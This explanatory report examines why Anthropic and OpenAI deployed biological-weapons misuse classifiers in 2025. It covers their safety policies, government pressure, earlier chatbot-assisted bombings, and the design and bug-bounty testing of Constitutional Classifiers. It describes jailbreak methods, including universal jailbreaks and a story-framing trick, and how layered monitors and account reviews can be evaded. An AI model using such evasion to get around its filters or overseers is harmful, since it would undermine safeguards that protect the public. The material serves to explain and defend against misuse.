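# AI misuse classifiers deployed before any catastrophic misuse: Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological safeguards

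## What misuse classifiers, capability thresholds and triggering incidents are

A misuse classifier is a separate AI model, or a small probe attached to the main one, that reads a conversation with a chatbot and blocks or reroutes it when the user seeks dangerous help. In May 2025 Anthropic added such classifiers to its model Claude Opus 4 to keep people from using it to make biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, with classifiers it calls monitors, for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks.

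No known attack had prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to switch on their filters. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of the company's filters at close to 5% of the total expense of running some of its models. Amodei added that people had already used language models in attacks, though not in biological ones. Reports of anything closer to a biological attack came only in September 2026, after both companies had switched on their filters. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed biological misuse among the activity that the company had disrupted since December 2025. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the scientists' use "could support" weapons development.

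### Training a model to refuse, and putting a filter around it

Before developers had classifiers, they trained the model itself to decline dangerous requests, and they still do. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes this refusal training as the baseline to which the company added its classifiers. Users can get around the training with prompts called jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its own research, reports a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The model blocked 14% of them with refusal training alone and more than 95% with classifiers added. Because the test is old and the prompts were synthetic, the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate.

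A classifier only produces a verdict, so a user who has got round the main model still has a second system to fool. The developer can also adjust it separately, so a newly discovered jailbreak calls for a new classifier rather than a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes the two products as a single model with different levels of safeguards. When a classifier raises a flag, the developer can refuse the request or hand it to a less capable model, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes. The drawback is that a company can remove a separate filter far more easily than it can undo a model's training.

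Developers keep refusal training alongside classifiers because classifiers miss some attacks, block some innocent questions and use computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, down from 23.7% for the first version, for a design in which a lightweight probe screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the 2025 summary, compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Extra layers help only if their holes lie in different places, because a trick that fools both the model and the classifier still gets through. OpenAI follows the same reasoning, and *ChatGPT agent*, the safety document it published with its agent, states that the company does not rely solely on training.

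An invented example shows when each check acts. A restaurant chain offers a cooking assistant and wants to keep its house sauce recipe secret. A customer asks how to make mayonnaise. The input check finds nothing about the sauce, and the assistant answers. The customer then asks for the sauce recipe, and the input check blocks the message before the assistant starts to reply. Next, the customer asks for a bedtime story in which a grandmother teaches a child to make her favourite dip. The message doesn't mention the sauce, so it passes the input check, and the assistant starts to write the recipe into the story. The output check scans the reply as the assistant writes it, detects the ingredients by the third line and cuts the reply off. Over the next two weeks, the customer asks forty small questions about vinegar, mustard seed and simmering times. Each looks like an ordinary cooking question,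 so neither check blocks it. A slower review of the whole account detects the pattern, an employee reads the history, and the chain closes the account.

The real systems follow this outline. OpenAI's monitors scan the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final reply. Automated systems and human experts then look for suspect accounts, which the company can ban and, in extreme cases, report to the police. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that offline monitors can be more accurate because no user is waiting for them to finish, although they run too late to stop the reply they are checking. If the input check in the sauce example had blocked the mayonnaise question, that would have been a false positive, and such errors make an assistant less useful for cooking.

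### Uplift, and why universal jailbreaks are the main target

The filters exist to limit uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do with other resources, such as a search engine. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, describes the experiment that would measure uplift best. Researchers would give determined people without expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and compare how often each group succeeds in making a weapon. Because this experiment would produce weapons, researchers use harmless stand-ins instead. The control group is essential because a model may do well on a biology quiz by repeating what any library holds, without adding to what people could already do.

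A single fact seldom matters much, so Anthropic does not design its filters to stop users from getting commonly available information, such as the formula of a known chemical. The biosecurity experts it consulted placed most of the danger in help with long processes, which fail often and raise new questions each time. A person cannot show a website a failed attempt and ask what went wrong. The internet is also full of contradictory advice, as Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out, and a beginner cannot tell which advice is right. Amodei compares the help a model could give to technical support over weeks or months. OpenAI's analysis of how an attacker would proceed gave the same time span.

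The worry about novices rests on an argument about who commits such attacks. Amodei holds that few people have both the skill and the wish to cause mass death, because people with the skill tend to have careers and a good deal to lose. A model that gave anyone the skill would break that pattern. The objection he takes most seriously is that the people newly enabled might not want this kind of weapon, or might lack the patience for months of work. He grants that this could be true but calls it flimsy protection, since one exception would be enough. Both sides are guessing about motive, which no test of a model can settle. Anthropic itself describes the whole scenario as low probability and high impact.

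If the danger lies in long, repeated help, a single successful answer is not worth much to a novice. According to Sharma and colleagues, a useful jailbreak must draw out detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way, and those answers must be reliable because a novice cannot check them. A prompting method that achieves this across a whole field is a universal jailbreak, which in effect turns a guarded model into an unguarded one.

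Suppose a project needs answers to twenty questions and a trick works on each with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest. The chance that it works on all twenty is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. With a universal jailbreak, the outcomes are not independent, because one that works on the first question will probably work on nearly all of them. The 1% is only an illustration, since real attackers can retry and mix their tricks. But every retry takes time and leaves another suspicious message for the account review to find, and the review has longer to find these messages if the attacker needs the model for weeks.

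Anthropic therefore does not aim its strongest safeguards at non-universal jailbreaks. By that standard, a single forbidden answer does not show that the filter has failed. The standard is sensible but hard to check from outside. Anthropic withholds its detailed threat scenarios to avoid encouraging attempts, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many leaked answers would be too many.

### Thresholds, and what "cannot rule out" means

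Filters cost money and annoy some users, so a developer needs a rule for when to switch them on. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. Karnofsky describes the general form as an if-then promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the release if they are not ready. The promise appeals partly because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive, or whether they ever will, can all accept it. The safeguards are required as soon as a model has the capability, and until then the developer pays for little more than the tests.

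Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both contain promises of this kind, and their biological thresholds are similar. Anthropic's threshold applies to a model that can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines its threshold, called High capability, as a model's ability to meaningfully help novices with basic training create biological or chemical threats.

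It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because most tests set tasks that are easier than the dangerous work itself, such as questions about laboratory procedure. A model with the dangerous ability should pass these tests, so one that fails very probably lacks it, though better prompting might have raised its score. A model that passes may have the dangerous ability, or it may just be good at answering questions. Once a model passes every easy test, its developer can no longer use the results to argue that it is safe, but they don't show that it is dangerous either.

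At that point, it matters whether a developer has promised to act only when a model is proven to have crossed the threshold or whenever it cannot rule out a crossing, because only the second promise requires filters on a model whose status is uncertain. Anthropic's policy takes this stricter form, also requiring the stronger safeguards when the company has not yet shown that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Karnofsky similarly recommends a buffer, so that the promise takes effect when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near.

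Both companies were in this position. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protection. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice, but was treating the model as High capability as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same explanation for the next major model. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice, but thought releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

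Precaution of this sort has drawbacks besides the expense of computing. The company may be filtering a model that never needed it, and may fail to persuade others to act on its doubts. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which quick tests no longer show that the risk is low and nothing yet shows that it is high. Laboratory trials might settle the question, but stronger models are out by the time the trials end. Anthropic found that this uncertainty made a weak case for asking governments and competitors to follow. Each developer also writes its own threshold and chooses its own tests, so how early the promise takes effect depends partly on how thoroughly the developer tests.

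### What can cause a safeguard, and how to tell

Companies usually add a new safeguard because of their own rules, a public harm or a law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported a similar distinction in a proposal to plan responses in advance for "specific model capabilities" and for "specific demonstrated harms".

A triggering incident is a publicly known harm or scandal that prompts a company to add a safeguard. It is recognizable because the safeguard follows soon after and deals with what went wrong. The company usually has to mention the connection because people are asking about it. No such incident is on record for the biological filters of 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical article about the launch of Claude Opus 4, grants that Anthropic had mostly avoided scandals. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm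 on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls the misuse report of September 2026 the industry's first known admission of its kind, which suggests that no company had disclosed an earlier case. There could still have been a private warning.

A law's influence is easier to trace, because a law has a text, a date and usually a penalty, and because it also prompts action from companies that had shown no interest before. In July 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted Transformer's judgment that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Amodei knew of both laws and had supported them, but he still wrote in January 2026 that nothing required a company to keep its classifiers.

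Crediting a safeguard to a company's own rule should rest on evidence that the rule predates the decision, that test results met the rule's condition, and that the safeguard matches what the rule prescribes. Anthropic's case fits these criteria well. Its policy dates from September 2023, and the company says it developed its classifiers to comply with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the policy's package of stronger protections, though this is the company's own account of its motives.

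By June 2025, OpenAI had already put early versions of its safeguards on models such as o3. Its framework did not yet require them, because the company still placed these models below the High threshold. OpenAI said it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It also used the early deployments to find faults in its systems. The company may have treated the threshold as a deadline and prepared for it, or its leaders may have wanted the safeguards anyway and simply written that view into the framework. Fear of a future law or scandal could also have led the company to deploy the same safeguards at the same time.

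These motives are hard to separate when a company adopts a filter, but they can become easier to distinguish later, when the cost grows or the rule changes. A filter that exists only because a policy requires it is likely to weaken once the company rewrites the policy, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

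## Promises, government pressure and law before the first deployments, 2023 to mid-2025

Anthropic and OpenAI had both written biological thresholds into their own policies by the end of 2023, well over a year before either released a model with filters under those policies. This timing is consistent with the claim that the filters came from self-imposed rules, but doesn't prove it. Governments were also working on AI in those years, and a company that expects a law may write its own rule first, hoping to shape the law or make it unnecessary. Comparing what the policies required with what governments were asking for at the time would be a fairer test.

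### Anthropic's policy, September 2023 to May 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely follow the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", where catastrophic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic measured the increase against search engines and textbooks but not other developers' language models, so that a rival's careless release could not make its own model appear to add less risk.

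Anthropic promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until world-class experts had attacked it, with its safeguards on, for at least "many dozens of hours" per topic without extracting information that would significantly enable a catastrophe. It also promised to use "classifiers or similar technologies" to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse, keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and fix newly discovered jailbreaks promptly. If these measures were not ready, it would delay the model. Anthropic expected these constraints to matter within "the next year or two", and they did after twenty months.

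According to the same policy, Anthropic was already using a classifier model at ASL-2 to identify harmful prompts and replies. The promise for ASL-3 was therefore a much stronger filter, aimed at catastrophic misuse and able to withstand attacks by experts.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, made the promise less specific. It separated capability thresholds from the safeguards required at each threshold, and it replaced the list of ASL-3 measures with a description of the result they should achieve. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Its biological threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. To apply it, Anthropic compares what attackers could do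 with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no expertise at the start.

The short definition joins making and deploying a weapon with "and", but the detailed definition in the appendix uses "or". Under the detailed wording, a model that helped people only to obtain a weapon would count.

Version 2.2 sets seven criteria for deploying a model above this threshold, and none of them mentions classifiers. The central criterion is that realistic attackers must be "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Another requires several layers of defence, with refusal training as the example. Anthropic therefore chose the new classifiers it switched on in May 2025 as a way to meet the criteria, but the policy did not specifically require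 them. Anthropic stopped listing required measures so that it could adapt its safeguards as knowledge improved. As a result, outsiders can no longer check compliance by looking for a listed measure.

The October 2024 revision also changed what triggered the promise. Under the first version, Anthropic ran predefined tests designed to give early warning, with a safety margin of six times the effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods). The company later concluded that the science of testing could not support such a precise margin. It replaced the fixed tests with a rule requiring the stronger safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed the capability threshold. This rule later applied to Claude Opus 4. The first version had a weaker form of it, under which a model that triggered a warning stayed on hold until the company confirmed that the alarm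 was false.

Two smaller revisions followed in spring 2025. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added a higher CBRN threshold for help to state weapons programmes. Version 2.2 came on 14 May, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, and narrowed the half of ASL-3 that protects the model against theft. Anthropic no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with continuing access to the systems that run the model. The change did not affect the filters, but it shows that a company can amend its own rules close to a deadline. Amendments required board approval, consultation with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and a public change log, but not the consent of anyone outside the company's governance.

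### OpenAI's framework and the end of the "medium" rule

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas of risk, one of them CBRN. A model was rated high for CBRN if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat. An introductory undergraduate biology course counted as basic training. A model was also rated high if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

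Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported at the launch that OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation. The company would run the same tests twice, first on a version without safeguards, tuned to be as capable as possible in the area being tested, and then on the model with its safeguards on. If the second score was still high, OpenAI had to hold the model back, although restricting it to trusted parties could count as a mitigation.

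The rule had little practical effect in biology. When OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025, it rated the version without mitigations as medium for CBRN, so the model would have passed without any safeguards. By April 2025, OpenAI held that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological risks, but it expected that to change soon.

OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, three months before it released ChatGPT agent. The new version dropped the low and medium levels. In biology and chemistry, High capability now meant giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, where "counterfactual" means beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Helping an expert create a new kind of threat no longer counted as High, and counted as Critical only if the threat was "highly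 dangerous". OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research.

OpenAI replaced the medium rule with a requirement that a High model have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. It called its old method of rerunning the capability tests "flawed". OpenAI did not explain this at length, but an example shows the problem. A model without safeguards might answer 80 of 100 test questions about weapons, while the same model with refusal training answers 5 because it declines the rest. The second score suggests that the danger has nearly vanished, but a user with a good jailbreak would get most of the 80 answers back, and the score would not reflect this unless the testers had tried the same jailbreak. The 2023 framework did tell testers to look for the worst known case, but even a thorough retest of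 the model cannot measure safeguards that work outside it, such as account bans or identity checks.

Under the new method, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways someone could use the model's ability to cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, present evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. They can argue that users will be unable to draw out the dangerous ability, that monitoring will stop users before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The framework's examples of monitoring include misuse classifiers, described as "auxiliary models trained to detect harmful tasks and jailbreak attempts". The examples are in an appendix, and OpenAI explicitly declined to treat them as a checklist.

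OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as a stronger requirement. The new rule does call for stronger evidence, since a retest alone no longer suffices, but it is a weaker public promise because it replaces a pass mark with the word "sufficiently". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The company's top leadership then decides, and can act without the group, though the board can reverse the decision.

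Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not already produce it, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that such dangers may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". OpenAI thus had a rule against waiting for a first attack before that rule applied to any model.

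### Voluntary commitments, a veto and a law not yet in application

Governments applied several kinds of pressure while the companies were writing and revising these policies, but none of it legally required a biological filter when Anthropic released one on 22 May 2025 and OpenAI did on 17 July 2025.

| Source of pressure | Key date | Binding on the companies when they released the filters? | Classifiers required? |
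|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | No, voluntary | No |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | No, voluntary | No |
| California's SB 1047 | Veto on 29 September 2024 | No, never became law | No |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Duties apply from 2 August 2025 | Not yet | No |
| EU code of practice | Published 10 July 2025 | No, voluntary | No, filtering is one example |

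The White House commitments came first, and Anthropic and OpenAI both made them. Under *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to test their most powerful new models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, including how a model could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development. They also agreed to publish reports on what they found. The text sets no level of danger at which a company must act and no steps to follow if a test goes badly. Two months later, Anthropic's policy set out both.

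The administration had called the voluntary promises a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. On 12 September 2023, a week before Anthropic's policy took effect, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the government as moving "urgently on regulatory action". Anthropic said it had modelled its policy on a framework from ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, and on "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US. OpenAI described its own framework as another way of meeting the July commitments.

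President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 came closest to a binding federal rule. It called for developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but it did not call for any particular safeguard. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. KQED reported in September 2024 that no bill in Congress as broad as California's had made it out of committee.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen organisations, again including Anthropic and OpenAI, went further than the White House text. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents). They also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit,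 in France in early 2025. Each company could choose its own safeguards.

Here the companies seem to have influenced the governments more than the governments influenced them, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such frameworks months earlier. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the UK government, Anthropic described its policy as a set of protocols "we are unilaterally adopting". Seoul made backing out more damaging to a company's reputation, since two governments had now announced the promise. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations also agreed at the summit to work on shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons.

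SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, came closest to making promises of this kind enforceable in the United States. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) summarizes the bill as requiring developers to adopt certain safeguards and policies against catastrophic harm, and creating a state board to oversee them. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) explained that it would have held developers to "reasonable care" and imposed a form of liability on them to prevent critical harms such as the creation of weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI opposed the bill. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, who supported it, commented that it mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. On that reading, it would have given legal force to documents that Anthropic and OpenAI already had, without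 adding a requirement for classifiers.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) quotes him as agreeing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but insisting that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science", which is hard to provide for a harm with no cases to study.

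The veto is only a rough test of Anthropic's motive, because other lawmakers, especially in Europe, were still working on AI rules. If Anthropic had kept its policy only to head off this bill, it could have relaxed the policy after the veto on 29 September 2024. Sixteen days later it published version 2.0, which was less specific about safeguards but still required them, and it had working classifiers in place in May 2025.

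The EU's AI Act is the strongest evidence that the filters were not purely self-imposed. It became law in August 2024, which gave both companies a year's notice that duties for general-purpose models would apply from 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models would have to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The accompanying code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, came out a week before ChatGPT agent. It lists CBRN risk as one of four risks that providers must examine, and gives filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a suitable measure.

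Even so, the Act did not require either company to use filters in May or July 2025. Models already on the market in August had two more years to comply, and the European Commission could not impose fines under these rules until August 2026. But Anthropic and OpenAI could anticipate the duties, and filters they built in the spring would still be useful that autumn.

Both companies have since separated legal compliance from their own policies. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its voluntary policy and covers its legal duties in a compliance framework first published in December 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the Preparedness Framework, has risk tiers for the same four dangers as the EU code. This separation fits the companies' account of their motives, but it came too late to be good evidence of what their executives were thinking in early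 2025.

### Chatbots and attacks before July 2025

By July 2025, no one was publicly known to have used an AI model in a biological or chemical attack, although two bombings in the United States that year did involve chatbots.

On 1 January 2025 a US soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and the explosion injured seven people. A week later police announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff said it was the first such case he knew of in the country. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against illegal activity. On 17 May a car bomb went off outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber and injuring four people. In early June federal authorities disclosed that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

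The Palm Springs bombing could not have prompted Anthropic's classifiers, which the company had been developing since long before the attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 five days after the bombing, before the public knew that a chatbot was involved. The Las Vegas case could more plausibly have influenced OpenAI, because the attacker had used OpenAI's own product six months before the company released ChatGPT agent.

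The safeguard does not match the harm, though, because conventional explosives fall outside both companies' biological thresholds, and both policies reserve their strongest measures for events on the scale of thousands of deaths. A company reacting to the Las Vegas bombing would probably have tightened its handling of questions about explosives, but when OpenAI revised its framework three and a half months later, it created no category for explosives. Its public reply also treated the attacker's questions as requests for freely available information, which is close to saying that the model had provided no uplift. Neither company cited either bombing as a reason for its biological filters. The attacks may still have made executives more willing to believe that people would misuse their models, but there is no public evidence of it.

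In 2023 Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, Claude 2 and similar models sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, though too unreliably to add much danger. From these results, it inferred a "real risk" that the next generation would reach ASL-3. The inference was at least a generation early, since the company did not apply ASL-3 to the Claude 3 models. Still, the test results gave people inside the company a reason to prepare, as an incident does in other industries.

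### How far "self-imposed" holds

No statute required Anthropic or OpenAI to deploy the filters. The companies also chose the most important details themselves, since no government text set a threshold based on whether a model could help novices or made classifiers a condition of release.

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their safety policies under some government pressure. They had promised the White House that they would test for biological risks, and officials were announcing that regulation would follow. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy cites the White House and Seoul commitments as promises it helps to satisfy, and it requires the company to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection. Anthropic also hoped that regulators would borrow from its policy, which gave it a reason to be seen following its own rule even when nobody could force it to. The head of the Federal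 Trade Commission had also said that regulators were keen to use existing powers against bad behaviour in the industry, and a company whose chatbot had helped with an attack could expect lawsuits.

Government pressure alone, however, did not get every company to publish a safety policy, much less deploy filters. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twenty companies that had joined the Seoul commitments by March 2025, but only twelve that had published a policy, although the deadline had been the summit in France the month before. Companies could miss that deadline without any legal penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI published their policies early and acted on them, but in the summer of 2025 they were still free to rewrite them, and both had reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

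## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: how they work and how they were tested

Anthropic published the method behind its filters in January 2025, four months before it released Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues named the filters Constitutional Classifiers after the constitution, a written list of rules that determines what each filter learns to block. They wanted the filters to withstand universal jailbreaks, to be cheap enough to run and unobtrusive enough for a real product, and to be easy to retrain when the dangers changed. Their first prototype held up well against attack but refused too many ordinary requests for Anthropic to sell it.

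### From a written list to a trained filter

The constitution is written in ordinary language and lists both forbidden and allowed content. Sharma and colleagues give a short example that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

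The allowed list also deliberately includes plainly harmful requests, such as how to make a fake ID or run a phishing scam. The classifier is meant to block only a narrow category of harm, and the main model is trained to refuse other harmful requests. Without these examples, the classifier might learn to block anything that sounds criminal.

Training on examples drawn from the allowed list, which covers harmless topics, improved the classifiers' resistance to attack by more than 40%. The improvement follows from how the researchers set the threshold, the score above which a classifier blocks. They first fix a limit on false positives, then choose the threshold that stops the most attacks within that limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry gives high scores to both, so the researchers have to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, and more attacks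 get through.

The next step turns the list into training data. A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless replies, and another model removes any refusals. Nobody has a stock of real requests for help with biological weapons comparable to the millions of messages that users report as spam. Synthetic examples let a company train a filter against a harm that has not yet happened, but the filter learns from what its designers imagine an attacker would ask.

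The researchers widen the range of examples through data augmentation, adding altered copies that keep the meaning. They translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. For the prototype, they also used automated red teaming, in which a model generates new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones. They dropped this data from a later version because its supposedly benign examples were too close to the forbidden categories and confused the classifier. The training set also includes harmless questions and answers from outside contractors.

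Anthropic fine-tuned language models on this material to make two classifiers. The input classifier receives everything the user has sent, placed in a template that describes what to look for, and predicts a one-word verdict. The output classifier checks the reply while the main model is still writing it.

### Why the output classifier scores every token

After each token (a word or piece of a word) that the chatbot writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the reply. The classifier works this way because users see the text as it is written. If it waited for the complete reply, users would either have to wait too or have already read the text.

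Sharma and colleagues trained it by minimizing this loss, a number that grows as the classifier's predictions get worse:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is a reply of $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which preserves the classifier's general language ability, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At each position $T'$, the second term compares the true label with the classifier's estimate from the text so far. It uses binary cross-entropy (BCE), which is small for a confident correct estimate and large for a confident wrong one.

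If a harmful reply has three tokens and the classifier puts the probability of harm at 10%, 50% and 90% after each one, the penalties are 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11, for a total of 3.10. A loss calculated only on the finished reply would be 0.11, which leaves almost nothing to correct. Most of the total comes from the first two tokens, so training pushes the classifier to recognize harm sooner, before the user has read most of the answer.

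The system cannot take back a decision to stop, so in use the highest score so far matters more than the current one. Training therefore shifts gradually from the current score at each token to the running maximum, completing the change three-quarters of the way through. Starting with the maximum would make training unstable, because each correction would reach only the highest-scoring token.

To test whether the filter stops replies early enough, the researchers took 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts and cut each blocked reply where the classifier would have stopped it. In 1.17% of the attempts, the part a user would already have seen was harmful. Both classifiers were more accurate in tests when they predicted a verdict as a word, but the researchers chose to score tokens because that made it simpler to check a reply as it appeared.

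### The first test, on a filter that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic first tested the method in a bug bounty, run with the security company HackerOne, that paid outsiders to find flaws. From 800 applicants it invited 405 people, including professors, experienced AI testers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and triggered the filter at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype filter, to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the participant got the model to answer, and paid $95,000 in total.

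Anthropic's figure of over 3,000 hours for this effort is an estimate. The researchers counted the blocks of time in which each participant sent messages, and chose the block length using a survey of 69 participants. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If participants exaggerated their hours in the survey, all three numbers would be too high.

A language model graded the answers against checklists drawn from the replies of a Claude model without safeguards. An answer earned money if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports met that threshold on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. Under a stricter criterion, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

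"No universal jailbreak" therefore means that no single method worked on all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail. Some answers still got past the filter, with more than 30 reports containing a half-detailed answer to the easiest question and four containing one to the hardest. Some of these answers were less useful than their scores suggested, because the grader gave credit for expected terms even where the text did not amount to usable instructions.

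One report at first appeared to answer every question because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which had worked correctly, though the distinction would not have mattered to a real attacker.

In some ways the contest was easier than a real attack. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and which of their answers had passed, and usually allowed them a second try. A novice trying to make a weapon would have nobody to check the answers. But participants had little reason to seek more than half the detail once they had earned their reward, and someone with a stronger motive might have kept going.

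The greatest limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The test showed that a filter this strict could prevent a universal jailbreak through thousands of hours of testing, but it did not show whether a filter that customers would tolerate could do the same.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate uplift from the result, using a project of 50 steps that must all succeed. They assumed that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their best participant's record, they assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting the fully detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of getting the half-detailed one. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 8% with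 an unguarded model to about 2 in a million with a guarded one, a reduction by a factor of about 36,000. Their own estimate, from sampling the model, was a factor of about 100,000.

They call the model illustrative, and its result depends heavily on the assumed 60% chance of getting the full answer. At 80%, the same calculation gives only about a 145-fold reduction. The model also assumes that the steps are independent, which would be false if an attacker had a universal jailbreak.

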